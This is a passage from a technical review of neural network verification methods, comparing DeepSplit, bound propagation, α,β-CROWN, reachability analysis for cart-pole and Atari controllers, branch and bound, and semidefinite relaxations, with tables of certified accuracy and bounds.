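Müller and colleagues' comparison of GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP shows how much tighter pre-activation bounds can matter on real networks. Both methods use bound propagation for the outputs, but CROWN-IBP takes its pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, whereas GPUPoly uses bound propagation for those too. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, CROWN-IBP certified none of the images and GPUPoly certified 648. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP for ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 3,289 of 10,000 images and GPUPoly certified 3,298. Tighter pre-activation bounds make little difference when nearly all neurons are already stable.

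In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the pre-activation bounds from bound propagation limit what DeepSplit can certify. Tighter bounds would shrink its triangle relaxations and could raise its certified accuracy at every ε. They could also change its lead over the linear bounds, which depend on the same pre-activation ranges. α,β-CROWN can tighten the pre-activation bounds as well as split neurons into cases, so its lead over DeepSplit combines two effects that the published figures don't separate.

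In the MNIST experiment, by contrast, almost all the time goes to computing pre-activation bounds. For a ResNet18 with 558,000 neurons, tightening every bound would require solving more than a million convex programs per image. At that size, DeepSplit has to start from bounds that take less computation, and its improvement over LiRPA depends on how tight those starting bounds are.

DeepSplit can use pre-activation bounds from any source, such as GPUPoly or bound propagation with optimized slopes. A verifier could also run several methods and keep the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound for each neuron. DeepSplit could then tighten only the ranges of unstable neurons, or only those in layers where wide ranges loosen the final bounds the most. Comparing solvers fairly requires giving each the same pre-activation bounds and counting the time spent computing them.

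### Later use of the code

Chen and colleagues released their code, but no one appears to have independently replicated any of the three experiments. The README documents a single run, which bounds the outputs of a fully connected MNIST classifier, and has no instructions for repeating the CIFAR-10 or ResNet18 results. The installation instructions include packages for LiRPA and for Wong and Kolter's method, which can supply the initial bounds.

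Two verification methods are called DeepSplit, which makes later use of the ADMM method harder to trace. The DeepSplit in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) is Henriksen and Lomuscio's branch-and-bound verifier, not the ADMM method. Many newer methods for large networks build on bound propagation instead. Chiu and colleagues (2026) write that bound propagation based on linear relaxations now scales to networks with millions of neurons. Their own method keeps the layer-by-layer recursion of bound propagation and adds tighter constraints.

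## Bounds obtained for control policies and dynamical systems

Chen and colleagues also tested DeepSplit on two kinds of networks used in control. One chooses actions in video games from screen images, and verifying it frame by frame is the same problem as verifying an image classifier. The other predicts the motion of a cart that balances a pole. Its output at one time step is its input at the next, so the bounds can get looser with each step.

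### The action of a deep Q-network

A deep Q-network takes a game frame as input and estimates, for each available action, the total future reward if the player takes that action now. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. Certifying a frame means proving that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the chosen action.

Unlike certified accuracy, this measure does not use a correct label. A frame counts as certified even if the chosen action is poor, and a network that always chose the same action by a wide margin would be certified on every frame.

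A certificate for one frame also doesn't bound the return, the total reward over an episode. If every frame of an episode had a certificate, the perturbed policy would take the same actions and earn the same return. In one of the tests below, 95.6% of frames have a certificate. At that rate, if frames were independent, only about 1% of 100-frame sequences would be fully certified. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real figure is probably higher, but most episodes are much longer than 100 frames. Once one action changes, the game can move on to frames that the test never sampled. But many changed actions don't affect the score, so a low share of certified frames doesn't imply a low return.

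Chen and colleagues used networks for BankHeist, Roadrunner and Pong that other researchers had trained on PGD attacks with ε = 1/255, or about 0.0039. Each network has 21,632 hidden neurons, about a third as many as the CIFAR-10 network. The pre-activation bounds came from Wong and Kolter's fast method. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 randomly sampled frames per game that each method certified:

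| Game | ε | Linear bounds | DeepSplit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.0016 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 4.4 |
| BankHeist | 0.0020 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 9.8 |
| BankHeist | 0.0024 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 13.2 |
| BankHeist | 0.0027 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Roadrunner | 0.0012 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| Roadrunner | 0.0016 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 1.2 |
| Roadrunner | 0.0020 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 3.2 |
| Roadrunner | 0.0024 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
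| Pong | 0.0004 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 1.3 |
| Pong | 0.0008 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 2.2 |
| Pong | 0.0012 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 2.2 |
| Pong | 0.0016 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 1.9 |

DeepSplit certified more frames than the linear bounds in all twelve tests. The size of the gain depends on how many frames have a linear bound just below zero, because only for those can a slightly tighter bound be positive. BankHeist has many such frames, so the share that the linear bounds certify falls by about 27 points for each 0.0004 increase in ε between 0.0016 and 0.0024. If we interpolate between the rows, DeepSplit's gains of 9.8 and 13.2 points there correspond to tolerating an ε only 8% to 9% larger. In Roadrunner at ε = 0.0020, tolerating an ε about 11% larger corresponds to a gain of only 3.2 points, because the certified share falls much more slowly as ε increases. A smaller gain in points therefore doesn't mean that DeepSplit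 tightened the bounds less.

In Pong at ε = 0.0004, the linear bounds leave only 3.9% of frames undecided, and DeepSplit certifies a third of those. At the largest ε in BankHeist and Roadrunner, both methods fail to certify most frames.

Chen and colleagues report no attack results for these networks, so it is unclear how many undecided frames an attacker could exploit. They also omit α,β-CROWN from the comparison, which did much better than DeepSplit on CIFAR-10 at the larger ε. They left out a fourth game, Freeway, because its network was unverifiable at nearly every ε they considered, so the three games in the table are the ones that are easier to verify.

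Every ε in the table is also smaller than 1/255. If the frames have the usual 256 grey levels, 1/255 is the smallest possible change to a pixel, so the certified range around a frame contains no other such frame. In that case, the certificates cover only changes made after the program converts the frame to floating-point numbers.

### Twenty steps of a cart-pole system

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can reach from given starting states. If that set avoids all unsafe states, the system is safe over the period analysed. If a network g maps the state at one time step to the state at the next, the state after t steps is the output of a feed-forward network made of t copies of g in sequence. Minimizing and maximizing each coordinate of this output gives a box that contains every state reachable at step t.

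The cart-pole system's four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular speed. A model predictive controller moves the cart, planning ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with layers of 4, 100, 100 and 4 neurons on 10,000 recorded transitions to predict the state 0.05 seconds later with the controller running. Chaining twenty copies of the network covers one second and gives 4,000 hidden neurons in 40 ReLU layers, which is far fewer neurons than in the CIFAR-10 network but many more layers.

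This network only approximates the closed-loop system, so bounding the cart's behavior requires both a bound on the network and a limit on its prediction error at each step.

The starting set was a box with positions from −1.8 to −1.6 metres, velocities from 0.5 to 0.7 metres per second, angles from 0.035 to 0.105 radians, and angular speeds from 0.2 to 0.4 radians per second. DeepSplit and α,β-CROWN each had 1,470 seconds per bound, or more than three hours for the eight bounds of a box. For comparison, Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories from random starting states. The ranges after 20 steps were:

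| State variable | Simulation | DeepSplit | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | −1.74 to −0.91 | −4.19 to 3.00 | −38.38 to 37.08 |
| Velocity (m/s) | 0.14 to 0.92 | −4.39 to 4.81 | −46.52 to 48.58 |
| Angle (rad) | −0.10 to −0.036 | −2.14 to 1.99 | −23.85 to 22.86 |
| Angular speed (rad/s) | 0.022 to 0.11 | −3.88 to 3.91 | −55.97 to 48.21 |

The interval for the cart's position is 0.83 metres wide in simulation, 7.19 for DeepSplit and 75.46 for α,β-CROWN. Across the four variables, DeepSplit's intervals are 10 to 13 times narrower than α,β-CROWN's but still about 9 to 90 times wider than the simulated ranges. Random simulation can miss extreme states and so underestimate the true range.

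DeepSplit's box is too wide to prove the most obvious safety property, that the pole stays up, although Chen and colleagues call it a reasonable over-approximation. If an angle of zero means upright, the pole is horizontal at 1.57 radians, which lies inside DeepSplit's interval. In the simulations, the pole tilted by at most about 0.1 radians.

DeepSplit and α,β-CROWN also used different pre-activation bounds in this comparison. DeepSplit tightened the bounds of all 4,000 neurons by solving linear programs on shortened networks, while α,β-CROWN ran on the whole network with its default settings and computed its own bounds. In a chain of 40 ReLU layers, tighter bounds in the early layers shrink the triangle relaxation of every later ReLU, so this difference alone could explain much of the factor of ten. Running α,β-CROWN with DeepSplit's pre-activation bounds would show how much of that factor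 comes from the bounds.

The default settings may also suit this problem poorly, since with only four inputs, dividing the starting box into smaller boxes is often more effective than splitting neurons. The test is good evidence that tightening layer by layer with linear programs helps on deep compositions, but weak evidence that ADMM is better than branch and bound. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern for other starting sets, but those runs have the same difference in set-up.

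DeepSplit's box is also not strictly proved, because the runs stopped at a tolerance and did not use the dual repair described earlier. The resulting errors are probably far too small to explain the gap between the two methods.

### How looseness builds up over time

Analysing a controller separately from the system it controls can loosen the bounds. Take a system with one state variable, x⁺ = x − u, whose controller computes u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This u equals x, so the state is exactly 0 after one step. If x starts in [−1, 1] and we bound the controller by itself, u can be anywhere in [−1, 1], and x − u anywhere in [−2, 2]. The interval doubles at every step, so after 20 steps it is about a million times its original width. The LP relaxation of the combined system preserves the link between x and u. It gives [−½, ½] after one step, and the interval halves at each step.

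*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports that, on a simple moving-mass system, methods that let the network output its extreme values from any state had large errors. The bounds from all the methods tested became looser as the number of steps grew. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces helped considerably, and an LP-based method that did this gave bounds five times tighter than an earlier semidefinite method in 1/150 of the time.

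A second source of looseness is the shape used to represent the reachable set between steps. Suppose a system rotates a point in the plane by 45° at each step, starting from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one step the true set is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If we rotate that box in the next step and draw a new upright box around the result, the new box is twice as wide as the original square. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide. But 20 rotations by 45° make two and a half turns, so the true set is the original square again. If we compose all 20 rotations first and draw one box at the end, we get that square exactly.

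#### All steps at once or one by one

*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022), a later paper that shares two authors with DeepSplit, studies this choice and calls the two approaches one-shot and recursive. The one-shot approach bounds the composed network directly from the starting set, as in the cart-pole test. The recursive approach bounds one step, stores the result as a box or another simple shape, and bounds the next step from that shape.

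They prove that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive bounds for any verifier whose constraints treat each layer separately. At each step, the recursive method's box contains every state those constraints allow, so every feasible solution of the one-shot problem is also feasible for the recursive problem. The recursive problem may have additional feasible solutions, so its minimum can't be higher. DeepSplit, the other LP solvers in this report and CROWN's backward bound propagation all satisfy the condition.

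The condition matters because the result fails for some verifiers. Forward bound propagation carries linear bounds from the input towards the output. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab found that it gave tighter bounds when applied recursively than in one shot on a network that imitates a two-dimensional oscillator.

They also tested a 4-100-100-4 cart-pole network, with a different starting set and with Gurobi as the LP solver. The recursive boxes became very loose within 8 steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30 steps. For the first 8 steps, the solver took 161.3 seconds with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursive method. The one-shot programs take longer because the last ones contain eight copies of the network.

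This second test also shows that a CPU solver can handle LP relaxations of this size, since thirty copies have 6,000 hidden neurons, compared with 4,000 in the DeepSplit test. Chen and colleagues didn't run Gurobi on the earlier test, so there is no evidence that operator splitting was necessary or even faster there. Its advantage should be clearer for systems with larger networks.

Bound propagation lost precision much sooner when Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab applied it to another cart-pole model, which combined a learned controller, learned dynamics and random disturbances. One-shot bounds were tighter for the first three steps, but both approaches then became too loose. The disturbances make this system harder to bound, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation.

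#### Compromises between the two

A verifier can also unroll a few steps at a time. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab recommend composing as many steps as time and memory allow. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) likewise treats the number of steps as a trade-off between tightness and computation.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies the idea to controllers that act on images. It divides the state space into cells and computes which states can be reached from each cell after m steps, with separate calculations for 1 to m − 1 steps. This is closer to a guarantee for a whole run than certifying single frames of an Atari game, because the analysis includes how each action changes the controller's next image.

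Another option is to keep the recursive approach but store a more detailed shape. In the rotation example, an octagon with sides at multiples of 45° removes the error because each rotation maps the octagon's set of directions onto itself. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab found that going from four sides to eight narrowed the gap between recursive and one-shot bounds on their oscillator. However, each additional side requires solving another optimization problem, and good directions are hard to find when there are many state variables. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) presents a method that adapts the directions to the system.

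### Controllers inside physical systems

Most recent work on controllers builds on bound propagation instead of solving the LP relaxation. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to use the library behind α,β-CROWN to bound one step of a closed-loop system and repeat the calculation over time, which is the recursive approach. The annual VNN-COMP competition tests networks in isolation, as the CORA team explains in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), so it offers little guidance on how well this works. The closed-loop problems are in ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying dynamical systems.

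*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which analyses the controller and the equations of motion together. It encloses each nonlinear term of the equations between two linear functions, so bound propagation can treat the term like another activation function. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either a neuron's range or the range of a state variable at any time step. Unlike DeepSplit's cart-pole test, it needs no learned model of the system, but it replaces continuous motion with discrete time steps, and the guarantee applies to the discrete version.

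CLIPPER computes sets recursively by default. If the set at some step is too large to prove the property, it recomputes that set with linear bounds that go back to the starting state. This limits the more computationally intensive calculation to the steps where it is needed.

CLIPPER produced a result for 10 of 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, compared with eight for CORA, the best of the other tools. The property is false in four of the 12, so those problems tested only whether a tool could compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties. It took 0.5 seconds for an adaptive cruise control system with 50 time steps, while the other tools that succeeded took between 10 and 111 seconds. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the docking spacecraft problem.

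CORA stores reachable sets as zonotopes, which can have slanted sides, while CLIPPER uses upright boxes. CORA gave the tightest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also faster on a unicycle model, taking 13.3 seconds compared with CLIPPER's 79.1. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the unicycle's turning, which rotates the reachable set as in the rotation example.

None of the six tools in this comparison solves the LP relaxation with operator splitting. Two of them encode the controller as a mixed-integer program and are much slower than CLIPPER, taking 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the unicycle.

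### Small linear programs after bound propagation

Linear programming can still help if the programs are small. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses it only in the last step of bound propagation, which normally maximizes a linear function of the input over a box. In control problems, the region of interest often has slanted sides, so the box around it contains states that don't matter.

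For example, suppose we want to prove that f is negative on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Bound propagation over the surrounding box [0, 1] × [0, 1] gives f(x) ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 0.5, at the corner (1, 1), which is too large to prove the property. Its maximum over the triangle is −0.5, so f is negative there.

Fit-LRP finds this second number with a linear program. If the region isn't convex, it divides the region into convex pieces, solves one program for each, and takes the largest result. The programs have one variable per state variable, not one per neuron, so a CPU solves them quickly. DeepSplit tightens the relaxation of the network itself, whereas these programs only remove the error from using a box at the end. In a spacecraft rendezvous problem, removing that error lowered one bound from +23.1 to −0.82 and proved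 the property without any splitting.

Yarbrough and colleagues also verified the stability of a robot arm and of a controlled epidemic model. For each system, a neural network defines a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must decrease along every trajectory outside a small neighbourhood of the target state. Proving that decrease shows that the system settles down over time, without unrolling any steps. Each Lyapunov network divides the state space into thousands of regions with slanted sides, on each of which the Lyapunov function is linear:

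| Method | Hardware | Robot arm: subproblems | Robot arm: time | Epidemic: subproblems | Epidemic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN on the whole state space | GPU | 56.5 million | 27,205 s | 127.3 million | 25,665 s |
| α,β-CROWN on each region | One CPU core | 303,942 | 9,701 s | 474,538 | 6,078 s |
| The same, with Fit-LRP's final step | One CPU core | 167,795 | 8,806 s | 366,869 | 5,791 s |
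| Fit-LRP with simple branch and bound | One CPU core | 135,290 | 8,253 s | 38,356 | 4,178 s |

On the epidemic model, Fit-LRP on a single CPU core was 6.1 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on a GPU. Most of this gain comes from treating each region separately. That change alone made α,β-CROWN 4.2 times as fast on the epidemic model and 2.8 times as fast on the robot arm, even though it moved from a GPU to one CPU core. Adding exact linear programs to the otherwise unchanged method then reduced the running time by only 5% and 9%, respectively. Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge that much of the advantage comes from dividing the problem into regions. They didn't run α,β-CROWN region by region on a GPU, so the results don't show that CPUs are better suited to the problem.

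The linear programs matter more for the hardest regions. One region of the robot arm has 11 slanted sides, and the property holds there by a margin of only 0.00005. With Fit-LRP's final step, α,β-CROWN needed 1,890 subproblems instead of 36,372 to verify this region, and 10.4 seconds instead of more than 100. The slowest region determines the total time when many processors share the work.

The baseline in these tests already included Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that uses linear constraints to discard parts of the search. Its developers say in the VNN-COMP 2025 report (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) that it cut problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions. Clip-and-Verify handles constraints one at a time, which is faster on a GPU than solving a linear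 program that includes them all, but gives looser bounds.

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further in that direction. Its solver for general nonlinear optimization attaches multipliers to the constraints and evaluates the resulting dual bound for thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. It finds the multipliers with a fixed number of gradient steps or with PDHG. The bound for each box can be looser than an exact linear program's, but the solver can examine many more boxes in the same time. It solved 421 of 505 test problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi. Fit-LRP has no GPU version yet, but one could be built with batched dual bounds of this kind if its final step did not have to be exact.

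## Methods that go beyond the linear relaxation

Even an exact solution of the LP relaxation leaves some true properties unproved. In the two-neuron network f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the LP minimum is −0.5, although f never falls below 0.5 on the box. Verifiers can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases, by adding constraints that link several neurons, or by including products of neuron values in a semidefinite program. Verifiers that split cases have done best in competitions, and they usually compute the bound for each case with bound propagation instead of an LP solver.

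### How much an exact solution gains

Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years measuring how much an exact LP solution adds to faster approximations. They compared three procedures based on the triangle relaxation:

- The greedy procedure is Wong and Kolter's fast method. It sets the multipliers by a formula, both for the pre-activation bounds and for the final bound.
- The intermediate procedure keeps the greedy pre-activation bounds and solves only the final linear programs exactly.
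- The full procedure also solves two linear programs per neuron for the pre-activation bounds, which gives the tightest result the triangle relaxation allows.

Salman and colleagues also proved that the full procedure marks a limit for a family of methods, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The procedure replaces each activation layer with the smallest convex set that contains its graph and changes nothing else. This relaxation's minimum equals the best bound that multipliers can give, even when a solver attaches them to the original, non-convex equations, as Dvijotham and colleagues do. The result covers ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and several other activations, as well as max pooling over windows that don't overlap. The barrier applies to DeepSplit, to the dual methods of Dvijotham and Bunel, and to CROWN.

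The table gives bounds on robust error, the share of MNIST test images that a network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. If the exact solver ran out of time on some images, its result is given as a range.

| Training | ε | Robust error from the exact solver (%) | Upper bound, full LP (%) | Upper bound, greedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
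| PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| For tight LP bounds | 0.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| For tight LP bounds | 0.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, the full LP certified almost 10% more of the test set than the greedy method, but this closed only 18% to 26% of the gap to the true robust error. For the network trained for tight LP bounds at ε = 0.3, the full LP closed 95% of the gap, but that network misclassifies 39% of unaltered images, so the near-exact bound has little practical value.

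Chen and colleagues later ran DeepSplit on a much larger CIFAR-10 network. They took the pre-activation bounds from bound propagation, as in the intermediate procedure. The results confirm that solving the LP more accurately leaves most of the gap open at larger ε, where α,β-CROWN certified far more images. But DeepSplit certified up to 890 more images than the linear bounds did, so a small gain in provable ε can be worth having.

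In the cart-pole test, much of DeepSplit's lead over α,β-CROWN may come from tightening every pre-activation bound in the chain of 40 ReLU layers. The small gains Salman and colleagues measured on shallow networks may therefore understate how much the full procedure can help on deep ones.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error one neuron at a time. In the two-neuron network, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, it can start by splitting on the first neuron.

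If it is off, then h₁ = 0. In the relaxation, h₂ is at most 2, so f is at least 0.5 and this case is settled.

If it is on, then h₁ = z₁. The triangle for the second neuron still allows h₂ = 1 at x = (1, 1), where the true value is 0. There h₁ + h₂ = 3 and the bound remains −0.5, so the verifier also has to split the second neuron:

- With both neurons on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so f is at least 0.5.
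- With the first on and the second off, h₁ + h₂ = z₁, which is again at most 2, so f is at least 0.5.

The three settled cases cover every input, which proves the property and gives the exact minimum. The verifier computed five bounds, including the inconclusive ones for the original problem and for the case where only the first neuron is fixed.

#### A multiplier for each split

Bound propagation also gives 0.5 in each of these three cases, but in general it loses information if it ignores the condition that defines the case. For example, the minimum of ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1] is 0. When the neuron is on, the function is x/2. The minimum of x/2 over the whole interval is −0.5, at x = −1, where the neuron is off.

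α,β-CROWN uses the condition by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the case z ≥ 0, it adds −βz to the objective. This term is never positive in that case, so the new minimum is still a valid lower bound, even when the verifier minimizes over the whole input set. In the example, x/2 − βx has a minimum of 0 when β = ½. For z ≤ 0, the added term is +βz. The function is then −x/2 + βx, and β = ½ again gives the exact minimum.

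In a deeper network, the backward pass adds −β or +β to the coefficient of z when it reaches a split neuron, then continues as usual. A case with 20 splits therefore needs only 20 extra numbers, which gradient ascent adjusts together with the slopes. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing as soon as the bound is positive.

#### When many cheap bounds beat one exact LP

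If bound propagation took a thousandth of the time of an exact LP solve, a verifier could split eight levels deep and bound all 511 cases in about half the time of one LP solve. The bounds may be looser than the LP's, but each split replaces a ReLU's triangle relaxation with an exact linear function in each case. Solving the original LP more accurately doesn't remove that relaxation error.

Chiu and colleagues (2025) directly compared three methods on the first 200 test images: α-CROWN; the exact relaxation with the tightest pre-activation bounds; and β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN. Each entry gives certified accuracy and average time per image for perturbations within an ℓ₂ ball. Accuracy under PGD attack is an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier could certify.

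| Network | PGD limit | α-CROWN | Exact relaxation | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 9% (75 s) | 36% (302 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 10% (0.6 h) | 16% (257 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 35.5% (63 s) |

Branch and bound certified more images than the exact relaxation on all three networks, and it took much less time on the two convolutional ones. A faster solver such as DeepSplit could solve the exact relaxation in less time, but it couldn't certify more images with it.

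Branch and bound works much less well when thousands of unstable neurons contribute to the error. On ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, β-CROWN took 289 seconds per image and certified 5% of images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN. Removing a few dozen of so many triangles hardly changes the bound, and each level of splits doubles the number of cases. Branch and bound is most useful when the initial bound is only slightly negative or a few neurons cause most of the looseness.

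DeepSplit could in principle compute the bound for each case. It would treat a fixed neuron like a stable one. All cases could share the stored inverses, and each could start from the multipliers of the case it was split from. The verifier would have to use the repaired dual bound, because discarding a case based on an unconverged objective value could miss a real counterexample.

The main obstacle is memory, which limits a 16-gigabyte GPU to about 2,500 cases at a time for the CIFAR-10 network. Each case also takes many iterations, whereas bound propagation gives a usable bound after one backward pass. Chen and colleagues report no test of DeepSplit inside branch and bound.

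### Constraints that link neurons

A verifier can also tighten the relaxation without splitting it. In the two-neuron network, ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Therefore

h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|) ≤ x₁ + 1.

Adding this joint constraint to the LP caps h₁ + h₂ at 2 and raises the lower bound on f from −0.5 to 0.5, without case splits.

The tightened single-neuron relaxation described earlier gives the same bound on f, using h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, but the joint constraint is stronger in general. For f(x) + x₁, for example, the joint constraint gives the exact minimum of 1.5, while the tightest relaxation of each neuron by itself gives only 0.5. Neither neuron reaches 1 near x = (0, 0) in the actual network, but the separate relaxations allow h₁ = h₂ = 1 at that point because they don't limit the two outputs jointly.

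Both kinds of constraint are too numerous to write down in full. A neuron with n inputs can need up to 2ⁿ inequalities, which is 134 million for a first-layer neuron with 27 inputs in the CIFAR-10 network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* shows how to find a violated inequality in time proportional to n, so a solver can start with a few inequalities and add others when the current solution violates them. The network's 62,464 hidden neurons form almost two billion pairs, so a verifier that uses joint constraints has to select a small number of groups that matter for the property.

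Mao and colleagues prove that even relaxations that constrain a bounded number of neurons and layers jointly leave a gap on some networks.

#### Constraints learned from settled cases

BICCOS, a component of α,β-CROWN, gets its joint constraints from branch and bound. It uses the variables a of the mixed-integer formulation, where a = 1 means a neuron is on and a = 0 means it is off. Suppose the verifier settles a case in which neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. No counterexample can have that combination, so the verifier can add

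a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1

to all the remaining cases. Before adding the constraint, it tries to drop splits that the proof didn't need, because a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more combinations.

In the two-neuron network, settling the case where the first neuron is off gives a₁ ≥ 1. By symmetry, the bound is also 0.5 when only the second neuron is fixed off, which gives a₂ ≥ 1. This leaves only the case with both neurons on.

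BICCOS improved only slightly on β-CROWN in the ℓ₂ tests. Chiu and colleagues (2025) report certified accuracy of 38% for BICCOS and 36% for β-CROWN on the fully connected MNIST network, and 6% and 5% on ConvLarge. These tests are hard for BICCOS because its underlying bounds are loose for ℓ₂ balls, so we can infer little from the results about its value for the ℓ∞ problems on which Chen and colleagues tested DeepSplit.

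#### Discarding inputs that can't be counterexamples

Clip-and-Verify, the recent addition to α,β-CROWN, discards parts of the search region that cannot contain a counterexample. For the two-neuron network, CROWN gives the bound f(x) ≥ 0.5 − x₁. A counterexample has f(x) < 0, so it must have x₁ > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the box.

With x₁ between 0.5 and 1, both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The upper sides of the new triangles are h ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5), so

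h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4.

The new lower bound on f is 0.1, which proves the property without splitting a neuron. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Clip-and-Verify applies this idea both when the verifier divides the input set and when it splits neurons. In each case it can remove part of the search region and tighten the pre-activation bounds.

### Solving semidefinite relaxations

Chiu and colleagues (2025) compared linear and semidefinite relaxations on the fully connected MNIST network in the table above, using the same pre-activation bounds for both. The LP-based relaxation certified 9% of the images and the SDP relaxation certified 53%. According to PGD, no verifier could certify more than 54%, so on this network the SDP relaxation, which includes products of neuron values, closes almost the entire gap left by the triangle relaxation. The network is small and they trained it to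 respond weakly to input changes, so the result may not carry over to other networks.

The difficulty is solving the SDP for larger networks. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid an interior-point method's dense factorizations.

**Eigenvalue bounds.** With multipliers, a verifier can move the constraints into the objective, which leaves a constant plus vᵀMv. Here v contains the number 1, the inputs and all hidden outputs, and M is a matrix that depends on the multipliers. If R is an upper limit on ‖v‖² for all allowed values, then

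vᵀMv ≥ R · min(0, λ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. Finding λ takes only repeated multiplications by M, each of which costs about as much as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The verifier never has to store the matrix P of products. But an eigenvalue routine that stops early usually returns a value above λ, so its output needs a correction before the bound is valid, just as DeepSplit's objective value does.

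**Low-rank factors.** Another approach is to write P as VVᵀ, where V has only a few columns. This product is always positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't have to enforce that condition. For the CIFAR-10 network, a V with ten columns would have 655,370 entries, while P has more than two billion distinct entries. However, the problem is no longer convex. A feasible V also gives only an upper bound on the SDP minimum, so the solver still has to find multipliers that certify a lower bound. The solver that certified 53% of the MNIST images uses low-rank factors.

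The ReLU conditions multiply only values from the same layer or from neighbouring layers. Chordal decomposition uses this pattern to replace the SDP relaxation's matrix P with one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. Each smaller matrix must be positive semidefinite, and matrices that share a layer must have the same entries for that layer. For the basic SDP relaxation, this doesn't loosen the bound.

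#### Operator splitting for the smaller matrices

The agreement conditions in a chordal decomposition have the same form as DeepSplit's consensus constraints, so ADMM suits them well. It would update each small matrix separately and then adjust the shared entries, repeating until they match. The update projects a matrix onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices by computing its eigenvalues and replacing the negative ones with zero. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2 off the diagonal has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Replacing −1 with zero gives a matrix whose entries are all 1.5. SCS, the general ADMM solver that Bunel, Hinder and colleagues tested on linear programs, handles semidefinite constraints with the same projection.

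These projections are still slow for wide layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, the matrix for the first two convolutional layers would have 40,961 rows and 1.7 billion entries, and ADMM would have to compute its eigenvalues in every iteration. A ReLU projection in DeepSplit takes a few operations per neuron, so moving from the LP to the SDP loses much of operator splitting's speed on networks.

#### One program for all classes

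*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) uses chordal decomposition but solves the resulting programs with MOSEK on a 64-core CPU. Its main contribution is checking all the wrong classes at once, whereas DeepSplit needs a separate run for each.

Boyer and colleagues introduce a variable qⱼ for each wrong class j. Exactly one qⱼ is 1 and the others are 0. They then minimize

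f_t(x) − Σ qⱼfⱼ(x),

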